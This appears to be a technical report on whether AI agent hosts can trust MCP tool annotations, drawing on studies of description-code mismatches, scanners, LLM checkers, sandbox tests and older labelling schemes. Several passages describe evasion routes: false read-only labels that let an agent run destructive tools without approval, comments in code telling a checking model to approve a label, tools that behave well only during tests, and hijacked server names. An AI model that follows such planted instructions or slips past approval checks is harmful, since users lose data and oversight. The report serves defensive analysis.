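So far, few users benefit, because nearly all the hosts in the study ignore the destructive label. If more hosts adopt the defaults, warnings will lose this role. They could still help users tell prompts apart, since users have more reason to stop and read when the author marked a tool destructive than when the author didn't label it.

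### When is a prompt worth its cost?

Whether a host should act on a safe label depends on the stakes as well as on the author. Asking costs the user some attention, and not asking risks harm if the label is false. The host should skip the prompt when

f × h × L < c

Here f is the chance that the safe label is false, h is the chance that a call to a falsely labeled tool does harm, L is the loss if it does, and c is the burden of asking. If correctly labeled calls are harmless, f × h is the chance that a call labeled safe does harm.

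The numbers in the table below are illustrative. The cost of asking is based on the assumption that a prompt takes six seconds of a person's time, at $60 an hour.

| | Company's own server | Unknown server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the label is false (f) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of harm per call if it is false (h) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that a call labeled safe does harm (f × h) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
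| Loss if it does (L) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss per call | $0.01 | $1.00 |
| Cost of asking (c) | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Decision | Skip the prompt | Ask |

The break-even chance of harm is c ÷ L, which is 1 in 10,000 for both servers.

Changing the possible loss can reverse both decisions. If the unknown server can reach only a scratch folder that would cost $50 to recreate, the expected loss falls to $0.05 and the host should skip the prompt. If the company's own server can do $1 million of damage to a customer database, the expected loss is $10 per call and the host should prompt the user, even though the company's engineers wrote the labels. A sandbox or a narrow OAuth scope reduces the possible loss, so a host can act on less trustworthy labels.

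The rule also assumes that the user will notice the problem when asked. A prompt prevents only the share of harm that users catch, so the left side should be multiplied by that share. If users stop half of the bad calls from the unknown server, asking saves $0.50 per call and is still worthwhile. If they click through so many prompts that they stop only one bad call in 20, asking saves $0.05 per call, which is less than the $0.10 it costs.

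### Lies and mistakes

An author may mislabel a tool by accident or on purpose, and the numbers in the rule differ between the two cases. The Pipeworx listing that marks `gmail_send` as read-only looks like an accident, probably from a template. Calling such a tool does harm only when the user didn't want the message sent, so h is small. A malicious author can build a tool that does harm the first time anyone calls it, which makes h close to 1. If one unknown server in 1,000 is malicious in this way, lies add another 1 in 1,000 to the chance of harm per call, which is as much as the mistakes in the table add when one label in ten is false.

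But an approval prompt is a poor defense against a deliberately false label. Suppose a malicious tool named `search_files` deletes the files it finds. When the host asks whether to run it, the user says yes, because the name and description seem harmless too, and they come from the same author as the label. The prompt is more useful for a tool named `gmail_send`, whose name gives the user a fair chance of noticing that the agent is about to send an email.

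A malicious author often doesn't need a false label to do harm. A local server is a program running on the user's machine, and unless a sandbox confines it, it can delete files before any tool is called. If a remote mail server holds a token for deleting mail, its operator can use that token at any time. A false label mainly helps such an attacker obtain data, because the host may then send the model's arguments, which can include confidential text, without first showing them to the user. The most important protection against a dishonest author is therefore the decision about whether to install the server and how much access to give it. It is fairly reasonable to treat installation as a sign that the user trusts the author to be honest, but it is very weak evidence that the author labeled the tools correctly.

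Carelessness also seems to be more common than deception. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries and scanned those from four. They found 833 servers with exploitable vulnerabilities in their code but only 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. The two counts measure different things, though, and a well-written false description wouldn't look suspicious.

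### Descriptions that don't match the code

The best evidence on mistakes concerns tools' written descriptions rather than their annotations. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that counted labels in popular GitHub projects, extracted 19,200 pairs of description and code from 2,214 Python servers. They found a mismatch in 1,907 pairs, which is 9.93 percent of the total, or 11.2 percent of the 17,030 pairs left after excluding 2,170 tools that had no description.

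Their definition has two parts. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

where Φ is what the tool is for and Ψ is the set of effects it has on its surroundings. The stated purpose has to match the code exactly, while the stated effects only have to cover the real ones. An author who warns of a deletion that never happens passes the test on effects, but one who leaves out a deletion that does happen fails it. MCP's annotations carry the same asymmetry.

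About three quarters of the mismatches concern a tool's purpose. The most common kind, at 35.4 percent, is a description that promises features the code doesn't have. The 24.8 percent of mismatches that don't concern purpose are undeclared side effects, meaning hidden changes to stored data or settings, hidden transfers of data to outsiders, and heavy use of computing resources.

Only some of these mismatches would make an annotation false. The table shows five real tools from the study, on the assumption that each tool's author chose annotations to fit its description.

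| Description | What the code does | Annotation that would be false |
|---|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF file to text | Uploads the file to an outside service | `openWorldHint: false` |
| Sends a document to a service and returns the text | Also saves intermediate files | `readOnlyHint: true` |
| Runs database queries "safely" | Runs any database command and saves the changes | `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: false` |
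| Reports the local weather | Looks up exchange rates | None, since it still only reads |
| Repeats a message | Adds a secret key to the reply | None, since it still changes nothing |

About 473 tools, or 2.8 percent of the pairs the team could check, had undeclared side effects. This is a rough estimate of how often an author who labels a tool by its description would get an annotation wrong. The true rate could be lower, because heavy resource use doesn't make any of the four fields false. It could be higher, because a mismatch in purpose can also hide a change, as in the database example.

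The team's checking program, DCIChecker, first collects the code behind each tool, following calls through up to three levels of the project's own functions and noting any sensitive operations. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the tool's description and code are consistent, and separately to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even just about the type of mismatch, the program uses a third prompt to have the two lines of reasoning compared and a decision made.

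Two researchers independently checked 400 pairs by hand to measure DCIChecker's accuracy, and a third settled their disagreements. DCIChecker was right on 387 of them, or 96.75 percent. However, half of the 400 were pairs it had flagged, while it flagged only 11.2 percent of all pairs. It wrongly cleared five of the 200 unflagged pairs. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 pairs it cleared, and about 13 percent of all pairs would be mismatches. Because this estimate is based on only five missed cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 16 percent.

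Mismatches also cluster by server. Thirty-five percent of servers had at least one, but 183 servers (8.3 percent) accounted for 60 percent of all mismatches. When a host's makers find one false description on a server, they have good reason to raise their estimate of f for all of that server's labels.

### How many annotations are false?

Nobody seems to have counted false annotations directly. In their census, Trofimov and Novikov recorded the labels that tool authors had declared but didn't compare them with the tools' code or behavior.

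The closest figures come from Yao and colleagues' scenario in which every host follows MCP's defaults. In that scenario, 5.4 percent of pairs would still run without approval, or at least 10.6 percent counting the tools their search rules missed. Because every host would behave alike, these percentages are also roughly the share of destructive tools with safe labels.

A host needs the reverse figure, the share of tools with safe labels that are destructive. Several earlier numbers can be combined into a rough estimate. About 21 percent of tools in the fully listed repositories were destructive. If 10.6 percent of destructive tools have safe labels, these mislabeled tools make up about 2.2 percent of all tools. In the census without Pipeworx, at least 34.5 percent of tools were labeled read-only or non-destructive. Dividing 2.2 by 34.5 suggests that about 6 percent of tools with safe labels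 are destructive.

This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because it combines tools from different collections. It also doesn't measure how many labels are dishonest, or even wrong, because Yao and colleagues define "destructive" more broadly than MCP's schema does. But the host in the earlier example is trying to avoid harm, and an unwanted email can do harm even if the tool's label was correct under the schema.

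### What the definition alone can show

The easiest check is to compare a label with the rest of the tool definition. For example, the name `gmail_send` contradicts `readOnlyHint: true`, and a program can detect that without inspecting any code.

Language models can infer a good deal from a definition. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, gave a model-based system only the names, descriptions and input formats of 177 tools on 20 popular servers. It looked for tools that could carry a prompt injection from outside content to the model, a risk that `openWorldHint` partly covers. Of the 95 tools that human evaluators confirmed as vulnerable, the system had identified 94, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. (That result doesn't count false alarms on the other 82 tools.)

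But the method depends on the definition being truthful. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that searches tool definitions for suspicious patterns, using both ordinary sessions and sessions in which researchers had tampered with MCP servers. The scanner caught 15.9 percent of the tampered sessions and raised false alarms on 16.3 percent of the others, so flagging 16 percent of sessions at random would have worked about as well. It missed attacks in unfamiliar wording and code changes that left the definition untouched. A better language model might recognize the wording, but no model can detect a code change by reading an unchanged definition.

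### Reading the code

Code is much better evidence. If a reviewer finds a line in `search_files` that deletes a file, the read-only label is false. Confirming a read-only label is harder, because the reviewer has to check that no function the tool uses changes anything, including functions in third-party libraries. If the tool sends a request to an outside company, only that company can read the code that handles it.

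Some servers can't be checked this way. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of 18,770 active servers in the official registry (16 percent) offered a remote address but neither a downloadable package nor a link to their source code. Even when a developer publishes a remote server's code, a host can't normally tell whether the server is running that version.

Security teams use scanners because there are too many servers to review by hand, but the scanners have a poor record. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran existing scanners on the 64,611 distinct MCP servers they had collected. The scanners rated 96.89 percent of the servers as risky, which gives a host little help in choosing between them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were real problems. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

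These scanners look for security flaws rather than false annotations, so their error rates are only indirect evidence about checking labels. In *FlowGuard*, An, Chen and colleagues (2026), several of whom also did the earlier work, offer an explanation that would also apply to labels, which is that existing scanners mostly judge suspicious signals in the text instead of what a server does when it runs.

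Other tests of scanners have had similar results. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), one reviewer checked 294 findings from a pattern-matching code scanner by hand and judged 56 percent correct. The reviewer counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so the scanner may be somewhat more accurate than that. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on add-on "skills" for the AI agent OpenClaw. Their ratings differed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three rated (38 percent). A host that accepted a "scanned" badge as proof of a correct label would therefore depend heavily on which scanner had issued it.

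### Asking a second model

A language model can understand code better than a pattern scanner can, and DCIChecker's results suggest that this helps. DCIChecker found 192 of 197 confirmed mismatches, while the two MCP security scanners in the same test found 50 and 21. The comparison favors DCIChecker, because the researchers drew the test cases from its output and the scanners had a different purpose, but the gap is large.

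In the same tests, the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether a description and its code were consistent, the model found 47 percent of the real mismatches. When they asked only whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but 21 percent of its alarms were false. When they asked both questions and used a third prompt to settle disagreements, it found 97 percent, and 4 percent of its alarms were false. The third prompt settled 153 of the 400 cases. A host that relies on the prompt "Is this label correct?" may therefore miss many false labels. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording than Sonnet 4.5, which dates from September 2025, but anyone building such a check should test it with both wordings.

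Models can also disagree about what a label means. The two models that classified tools for Yao and colleagues came from different companies and could both read the code, but they agreed on whether a tool was destructive in only 89 percent of cases. The human reviewers agreed with the models' final label on 51 of the 56 tools the reviewers felt sure about. In the other five cases, only the models called the tool destructive. Errors in that direction cause extra prompts rather than unapproved deletions, so they matter less when the aim is to verify a safe label. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how "destructive" is defined, which a more capable model wouldn't fix.

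A dishonest author can also put instructions for the checking model in the code, such as a comment telling it to approve the label. Yao and colleagues told their models to treat the code as untrusted data and ignore any instructions inside it. That is a sensible precaution, but models don't always obey such warnings, which is why prompt injection works.

### Test runs in a sandbox

A test run can settle some questions that reading the code leaves open. The tester calls the tool on harmless data in a sandbox, then compares the files and network traffic from before and after the call. If `search_files` deletes a test file, its read-only label is false.

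*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) used test runs to check automated findings. Its system combines a language model's suggestions with fixed checks of the code, and it produced 27,123 reports of possible security risks across 10,121 servers. The researchers tested 150 of these reports, from 100 servers, in a sandbox and reproduced the effect in 124 (83 percent). The other 26 may have been false alarms, or the researchers may not have found the conditions that trigger the effect.

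Nineteen of the confirmed reports involved a chain of tools, in which one call sets up another. The effect never appeared when the researchers called only the last tool in the chain, so testing each tool separately would have missed all 19.

Clean test runs are also weak evidence that a label is true. If a tool behaves well in n randomly chosen calls, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n of calls, so after 300 clean calls it could still misbehave in one call in 100. To get below the break-even chance of 1 in 10,000 from the earlier example, the tester would need about 30,000 clean calls, and they would have to resemble the calls that real agents make. A malicious author can write a tool that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards, for example by waiting until a certain date.

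Many servers are hard to test. Chen and colleagues had to build a system of several AI agents to install and repair servers automatically, and it made more than 37,288 of them testable. Zhang and colleagues found that 6.4 percent of the registry's servers require a password or key to connect.

The tester can't watch the machine a remote server runs on, but can often check the effects from outside. To test `read_mail`, the tester could create a mailbox with the mail provider, call the tool through MCP, and then open the mailbox directly to see whether anything changed. This would reveal a deleted message or one newly marked as read, but not whether the server's operator had kept a copy of the mail.

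### Signatures and hardware attestation

Cryptography can answer two narrower questions, namely who published a tool definition and which program a remote server is running.

An author digitally signs a tool definition with a secret key, and any host can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the definition and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the label is true, because an author can also sign a false label.

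Knowing the publisher is still useful, because a host's trust in a label usually depends on its trust in the person or company behind it. Li and Gao found ways for an attacker to take over a server that already has a registry listing. Some authors had published example configurations that contained their own access tokens. Others had deleted or renamed a GitHub account that a registry still linked to, so an attacker could register the old name and supply different code. A signature would expose an attacker who had claimed an old name, unless the attacker had also stolen the author's key.

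Someone other than the author, such as an auditor, could also review version 2.3 of a mail server and sign a statement that its labels are accurate. The host then has to trust the auditor's honesty and skill, but one auditor can review servers by many authors the host knows nothing about.

Hardware attestation lets a host check whether a remote server is running its published code. Some processors can compute a fingerprint of the software loaded into a protected area of memory and sign it with a key built into the chip. If the fingerprint matches the version an auditor reviewed, the host has strong evidence that the server is running that version. This requires the server's author to publish a build that others can reproduce, and the host to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation also covers only the program inside the protected area, so if `delete_mail` passes its request to a mail provider,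 attesting the MCP server doesn't show the host how the provider handles it.

In principle, a host could combine these methods by accepting a read-only label only if an auditor had reviewed one version of the code and signed the result, and the server could prove it was running that version. Every change to the tool would require a new review.

A careful review is worth the expense only if people use the tool often enough. Suppose the review costs $500 and lets hosts skip a prompt on each call that would have cost the user $0.10. The review pays for itself after 5,000 calls. A popular server may receive that many in an hour, but someone who reviews an obscure server for their own use may never make that many. The cost per user falls if one organization does the review and many hosts rely on the result.

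## What happened to earlier self-declared labels on the web and in app stores?

Nobody seems to have counted false annotations on MCP tools, but researchers have counted false labels in older systems where website and app developers described what their own software did. Those systems ran long enough to show how developers behave once browsers, app stores or users start relying on the labels.

### Links that deleted things

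Under HTTP's rules, a GET request only fetches something, so a program should be able to send one without asking permission. Google's Web Accelerator, released in May 2005, relied on this. It fetched each link on the page a user was viewing so that the next click would seem faster.

Following a link sends a GET request, and many sites had put actions behind ordinary links, so the accelerator triggered "delete this" links along with all the others. Jason Fried warned other developers about it in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the blog of the software company 37signals. In *Potential Problems with Google Web Accelerator*, Freitag quotes Fried as saying that customers had reported their pages "disappearing" in the company's Backpack application. eWeek reported that a few users also complained about deleted accounts and that 37signals began blocking the accelerator.

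Some developers had put an "Are you sure?" prompt behind their delete links, but the accelerator bypassed it, as Fried complained in a post quoted by Gruber (2005). The prompt was a script that ran only when somebody clicked the link, and the accelerator requested the link's address without clicking.

The faulty links were "as old as the web itself", according to the programmer Ian Bicking. They had done little harm because search engine crawlers, which also follow links, can't normally log in to a stranger's account, but Web Accelerator could follow links on pages the user had already logged in to. A false label became dangerous when a program relied on it and had the user's access, as an AI agent does.

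Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Under the standard, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, but Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions. Bicking preferred Mozilla's approach of prefetching mostly links that a page's author had marked for it. Google planned to work on its own solution and to tell the affected sites to fix their caching settings. A later version seemed to skip addresses containing a question mark, which often carry instructions to the site.

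MCP's defaults avoid the accelerator's main mistake, because a host that follows them assumes an unlabeled tool may change things. Like Mozilla, it waits for an explicit mark. But explicit marks can also be wrong. The listing for the `gmail_send` tool, for example, marks it read-only. A host that ran read-only tools in advance to save time could send an email before the user had finished checking it.

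### P3P and the browser that accepted nonsense

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) resembles MCP's annotations more closely, since its only purpose was to describe behavior. The web standards body W3C published it in 2002. A site could send a "compact policy", a string of three- and four-letter codes, with each cookie (a small piece of data that lets a site recognize a returning browser). Versions 6 to 8 of Microsoft's Internet Explorer used the codes to decide whether to accept the cookie.

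In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) checked compact policies from 33,139 websites for invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions. They found at least one such error on 11,176 sites, or 34 percent. This is a lower bound on the share of sites with inaccurate policies, because a well-formed policy can still misdescribe the site.

Many of the errors were typing mistakes or misunderstandings, but Leon and colleagues concluded that most came from administrators who wanted to get past Internet Explorer's filter. The browser checked only for unacceptable combinations of codes. It ignored unrecognized codes and never checked that the required ones were present. The table shows how its default settings treated a cookie from a third party, such as an advertising company.

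| What the third party sent | What the browser did |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Rejected the cookie |
| An honest statement that it collected identifiable data and offered no choice | Rejected the cookie |
| A meaningless code | Accepted the cookie |
| A well-formed but false policy | Accepted the cookie |

The browser could block a site's cookie because of an honest policy, but it accepted meaningless ones. Amazon's entire policy was the invented code "AMZN", and Facebook's in 2009 was "HONK". The browser would have rejected only 381 of all 33,139 policies, about 1 percent.

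Administrators also copied policies from one another. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid three-code policy as a workaround for a technical problem, and that policy appeared 2,756 times in the sample. Another policy, from a blog post on beating the filter, appeared 4,360 times and contained none of the errors the researchers could detect automatically. They manually checked 30 of the sites that used it. They found no readable privacy policy on 15 of them, and the policies on the other 15 did not match the codes.

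Neither the law nor certification corrected this. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. That January, Cranor (2002) had warned on a W3C mailing list about a scheme to send a policy that would pass the filter, plus an extra code meaning, in effect, "just kidding". Cranor wrote that many people thought the US Federal Trade Commission would consider this deceptive. But by 2010 the commission had not acted against any company over a machine-readable policy. The privacy certifier TRUSTe had approved 391 sites that sent compact policies, and 134 of them (also 34 percent) had errors, so sites with the seal were no more likely than others to have a valid policy.

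P3P is a warning about the most effective change that Yao and colleagues considered, in which every host asks the user about any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive. Their estimate of its benefit assumes that today's labels stay the same. But if a missing label led to extra prompts, tool developers would have a reason to label their tools safe, and some would copy the label from elsewhere.

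Stricter checking by the host would help only partly. Leon and colleagues expected that if Internet Explorer had rejected malformed policies, sites would have fixed their errors, but harder-to-detect errors might have replaced them. MCP's four fields accept only true or false, so a value like "HONK" would be invalid. But the host would still accept valid values copied without thought, as the blog's policy was.

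### Android permissions that few people read

Early versions of Android, Google's phone system, listed an app's requested permissions before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Unlike labels, these permissions were enforced by Android, so the list was a reliable guide to what an app could access. Its weakness was that it relied on users to read and understand it.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In the survey, 17.5 percent claimed to look at permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory, 17 percent looked at them and 42 percent were unaware that permissions existed, according to slides by co-author Serge Egelman (2012). Those laboratory percentages represent only about four and ten people, but the first is close to the survey's 17.5 percent. Only 3 percent of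 survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved the more sensitive permission requests to the moment of use. An app now asks for the user's location when it first needs it, and the user can refuse and still use the app. The timing gives the request context but doesn't explain the permission. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris et al., 2024) cites a study of the newer system in which most users still couldn't work out what each group of permissions protected. It also cites research in which people refused more often when the request described the personal information in detail.

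Approval prompts for tool calls already appear at the moment of use and can show the call's arguments. The old installation screen is closer to a user connecting a server and approving all its scopes at once. The host's software reads the annotations, so the user's attention matters only when a label leads the host to ask the user a question.

### Privacy labels in the app stores

Apple added privacy labels to its App Store in December 2020, and Google made its version, the Data Safety section, mandatory in July 2022. Both summarize what data an app collects and what happens to that data, and both rely on the developer's word. When Google introduced its labels, it removed the store's permission list, which it generates automatically from a file in each app. It restored the list after developers objected.

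Researchers have since run thousands of apps, recorded the data they handled and compared it with the declarations. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for iPhone apps, and Arkalakis and colleagues did it for Android apps. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested apps from Google's Spanish store, and *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset.

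| Audit | Apps | What counted as a discrepancy | Apps with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Apple | 5,102 | Data or purposes missing from the label or misstated | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues, Google | Almost 5,000 | Data accessed or shared but missing from the label | 81% |
| Moran and colleagues, Google | 2,441 | Data sent but missing from the label, in a few categories | 7.7% |
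| Xiong and colleagues, Apple | 324 | Data sent but missing from the label, privacy policy or manifest | 58% |

The Google figure fell from 81 to 7.7 percent mostly because the two audits measured different things, so the drop is poor evidence that labels have improved. Google counts data as "collected" only if it leaves the device, as *KeyDroid* (2025) explains, but Arkalakis and colleagues also counted data that an app only accessed. Their figure for data shared with others is lower, at 43.1 percent. Moran and colleagues ran each app for five minutes and could check only a few kinds of data, and they warn against reading their low figure as proof that labels are accurate.

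The Apple figures also have limits. The 67 percent is not a rate for the whole store, because Xiao and colleagues chose apps whose code could read sensitive data or whose label conflicted with the privacy policy. The 58 percent covers three documents and is a share of all 324 headset apps, including 77 that sent no data during the 20-minute test. Among the 247 that did send data, the share was 76 percent.

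An audit of MCP annotations would have the same definition problem. The error rate for `readOnlyHint` could be low or high depending on whether the auditor counts writing to an access log as a change.

Other researchers have compared labels with privacy policies, which is easier because nobody has to run the app. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026) found at least one inconsistency in over 90 percent of 6,051 Android apps. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found discrepancies in about 53 percent of 7,770 popular Android games. A disagreement shows that one document is wrong or vague, but not which one. Silva and colleagues also searched the games' code for places where it might access sensitive data. The policies disclosed 66.8 percent of these possible accesses, and the labels disclosed 36.4 percent.

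### Developers who didn't know

Much of the undeclared data went out through code the app's developer had not written. Apps commonly include ready-made components for advertising, payments or usage statistics, and the developer must declare what those collect too. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59 percent of the discrepancies to such components and 41 percent to the app's own code.

The component makers' advice was often flawed. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides that these companies wrote to help developers fill in Apple's label, and found 14 of them incomplete, incorrect or vague. One company's component collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare location data. When Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of 119 headset apps, ten replied. Four of those had based their declarations on what the component makers told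 them, and two agreed to improve their disclosures.

An MCP server's author can be in the same position. A tool that passes a document to another company's service isn't read-only unless that service is, and the author may know the service only from its documentation.

A machine-readable format didn't solve the problem either. Since May 2024 Apple has required a "privacy manifest", a file inside the app that software can check during review. Xiong and colleagues found manifests in 84 of the 324 headset apps, and 41 of them conflicted with the app's traffic. In 23 manifests, the developer had set the tracking field to false although the app sent data to known tracking companies. A program can confirm that the field is filled in, but finding this kind of error requires running the app.

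### What kept labels accurate

These cases suggest that labels are more reliable when a false one causes trouble that somebody notices. When Web Accelerator relied on the GET rule, customers complained, and 37signals found the cause within days. Internet Explorer relied on P3P just as heavily, but a false policy only let a cookie through, which the site wanted and the user didn't see. If the same is true of tools, a false `readOnlyHint` on a tool that deletes files should be discovered fairly quickly once hosts act on it, but a false `openWorldHint` on a tool that leaks data could go unnoticed for years.

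Accuracy also improves when the label comes from the mechanism that enforces it. An Android app can't use a protected function unless its developer has listed the permission, so leaving the permission out breaks the app. For tools, this would mean labeling a tool read-only because its access token lacks permission to write.

Review before listing works only if the reviewers test the label itself. TRUSTe's seal evidently didn't cover compact policies, and Apple's review let through manifests that didn't match 20 minutes of recorded traffic. The directories that now review agent tools could make the same mistake. Google can also penalize a false label by blocking the app's updates or removing it from the store, but this is a weak deterrent if the developer expects nobody to compare the label with the app's behavior.

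### Where the comparison fails

MCP's labels are much simpler than the app stores'. Apple's label covers 32 kinds of data and six purposes, so a developer has to get 192 possible pairs right. An MCP developer answers at most four yes-or-no questions about each tool. Error rates from app stores are therefore a poor predictor of error rates in MCP annotations, although a single wrong answer about a tool can lead to the loss of a user's files.

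Apps are easier to audit, however, because researchers can install each one on a device they control and read its traffic, which they can't do with a remote MCP server.

Another difference is that a language model reads the tool's description, where a malicious author can plant a prompt injection that steers the agent toward other tools. A person who misreads a privacy label may install the wrong app, but won't take the label's text as a command. The annotations don't carry the injection risk if only the host's code reads them, since a true-or-false field can't contain an instruction. But accurate annotations are no evidence that the description beside them is safe for the model to read.

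## What happens when tools, or the meanings of labels, change?

A label that is accurate when a host first relies on it can be wrong a month later. The tool's behavior can change without an update to the label, the label can change even though the tool behaves as before, or people can start to interpret the same label differently. The table gives an example of each using the mail server.

| What changes | Example | New behavior? | New tool definition? |
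|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | `read_mail`, labeled read-only, starts deleting newsletters after returning them | Yes | No |
| Label | `delete_mail` goes from `readOnlyHint: false` to true | No | Yes |
| Meaning | A host's makers start counting irreversible actions as destructive, so `send_mail` no longer fits its `destructiveHint: false` | No | No |

A host can detect the new label on `delete_mail` by comparing tool definitions, and the new behavior of `read_mail` by testing what the tools do. Each check misses the other change, and neither helps with `send_mail`, because nothing on the server has changed.

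### A label lost in a rename

Developers can change a label by accident while editing something else. GitHub's coding agent runs a tool without asking for approval only if `readOnlyHint` is true. GitHub merged an older tool on its MCP server, `get_review`, into `pull_request_read`, which is labeled read-only. Calls under the old name still worked, but according to a bug report on GitHub, the old name could reach the agent without the label. The agent then asked users to approve reading a review.

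The agent's developers decided not to treat missing labels as read-only, because the agent would then have run too many tools without asking. GitHub made the labels on its server more reliable instead. *OSS release prep* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) describes a change, merged in May 2026, that stops the server from building if any tool leaves `readOnlyHint` unstated. GitHub wrote the server in Go, where a program can't distinguish an unset yes-or-no field of this kind from false, so a forgotten label used to look like a deliberate `false`. All 97 tools passed the new check, but it confirms only that a developer set the field. A tool that deletes files would still pass with `readOnlyHint` set to true.

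### How often servers change

Two studies measured how often server entries in MCP's official registry change. *Same Name, Different Server*, by Obada Kraishan, compared successive versions of each server. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, by Bharti (2026), compared 120 snapshots of the registry taken over 88.6 days.

| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 8,900 with more than one version | Those already listed at the start of a 30-day window |
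| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | April 30 to July 28, 2026 |
| What counts as a change | New description, package or remote address | A change to any field of the registry record |
| Share that changed | 51.1% | 11.9% within 30 days |

The percentages differ mainly because the studies included different servers. Kraishan left out 12,743 servers with only one version, since there was nothing to compare. The 4,547 servers that changed are 51.1 percent of the remainder but 21 percent of the registry. Bharti's overall result is similar, with 4,652 of 18,748 servers, or 25 percent, changing at least once in just under three months.

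The 11.9 percent figure covers only one month and leaves out servers that joined during that month, though new servers tend to change the most. Among servers that Bharti followed from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 server-days. Kraishan likewise found that at least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared.

Changes also come mostly from a few servers. The most active 5 percent accounted for 61 percent of all changes in Bharti's data. On a typical day, 1.47 percent of servers changed. If these had been a random selection each day, 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36 percent, of servers would have changed within 30 days. The measured 30-day share is a third of that because the same servers kept changing.

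Kraishan calls a change "silent" if a server keeps its identifiers but its description or destination changes, and found silent changes in 40.6 percent of the 8,900 servers. About nine in ten of these servers had a changed description, though the change may have been as minor as a corrected typo. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2 percent) kept their name but moved to a different internet address. Kraishan assumes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

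Neither study observed annotations. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, and the description that Bharti tracked summarizes the whole server in at most 100 characters. An author can relabel every tool without changing the registry record, so nobody knows how often labels change.

The blurbs suggest that servers keep gaining tools. In the 861 blurbs that give a tool count, authors raised the count 248 times and lowered it 17 times. One server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. A user who had approved that server the day before could not have checked the labels on the 19 new tools.

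These changes also make reviews outdated. Bharti tested whether a reviewer could save work by rechecking only the 5 percent of servers that had changed most in the past. This caught about 20 percent of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed. It caught none of the new arrivals, which made up about half of all servers with a new description. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its description changes, which happens about 39 times a day across the registry, and reviewing the whole registry at regular intervals.

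A program can reread 39 descriptions a day very cheaply, but reviewing the code after each change, at the $500 assumed earlier, would cost almost $20,000 a day. The reviewer also needs current input. Of the 18,543 verdicts in force from Bharti's own scanner, 747 were for descriptions that the registry no longer published. About half of those were out of date from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry.

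### How a fingerprint works

A host can detect a changed tool definition by storing a fingerprint, which is a cryptographic hash of the definition. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different code. For `delete_mail`, the procedure could be:

1. When the user approves the mail server, the host writes the tool's definition in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces. The same content then always gives the same text.
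2. The host computes the hash of that text and stores it with a copy of the definition.
3. Whenever the host fetches the tool list again, it repeats the calculation.
4. If the hashes match, the host uses the tool as before. If they differ, it blocks the tool and shows the user or an administrator what changed.

The host keeps the copy because a hash reveals only that something changed, not what.

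The fingerprint protects labels only if the hash includes the annotations. Suppose the host hashes only the name, description and input format, which the model uses to choose and call a tool. The mail server's author then changes `readOnlyHint` from false to true. In the table, A, B and C are three different hashes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `delete_mail` | `delete_mail` |
| Description | Permanently delete one message | Permanently delete one message |
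| Input format | `message_id`, required | `message_id`, required |
| `readOnlyHint` | false | true |
| Hash without annotations | A | A |
| Hash with annotations | B | C |

The hash without annotations doesn't change, so the host accepts the new definition. If the host skips the prompt for read-only tools, the agent can now delete mail without the user's approval. If `destructiveHint` remained true, Codex would still prompt the user, because its rule checks that field first.

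Published schemes differ in whether they cover annotations. GitHub stores a snapshot of each tool definition, including its annotations, with its server's code to "ensure changes are intentional", according to its instructions for contributors. These snapshots help GitHub's developers catch their own mistakes but don't protect users of other servers. Kraishan recommends that hosts store each server's address and a hash of its package. The hash would reveal a new label on a local server, because the package contains the labels, but a host has no package to hash for a remote server. Bharti's hashes cover only the registry record, so they would miss every change to an annotation.

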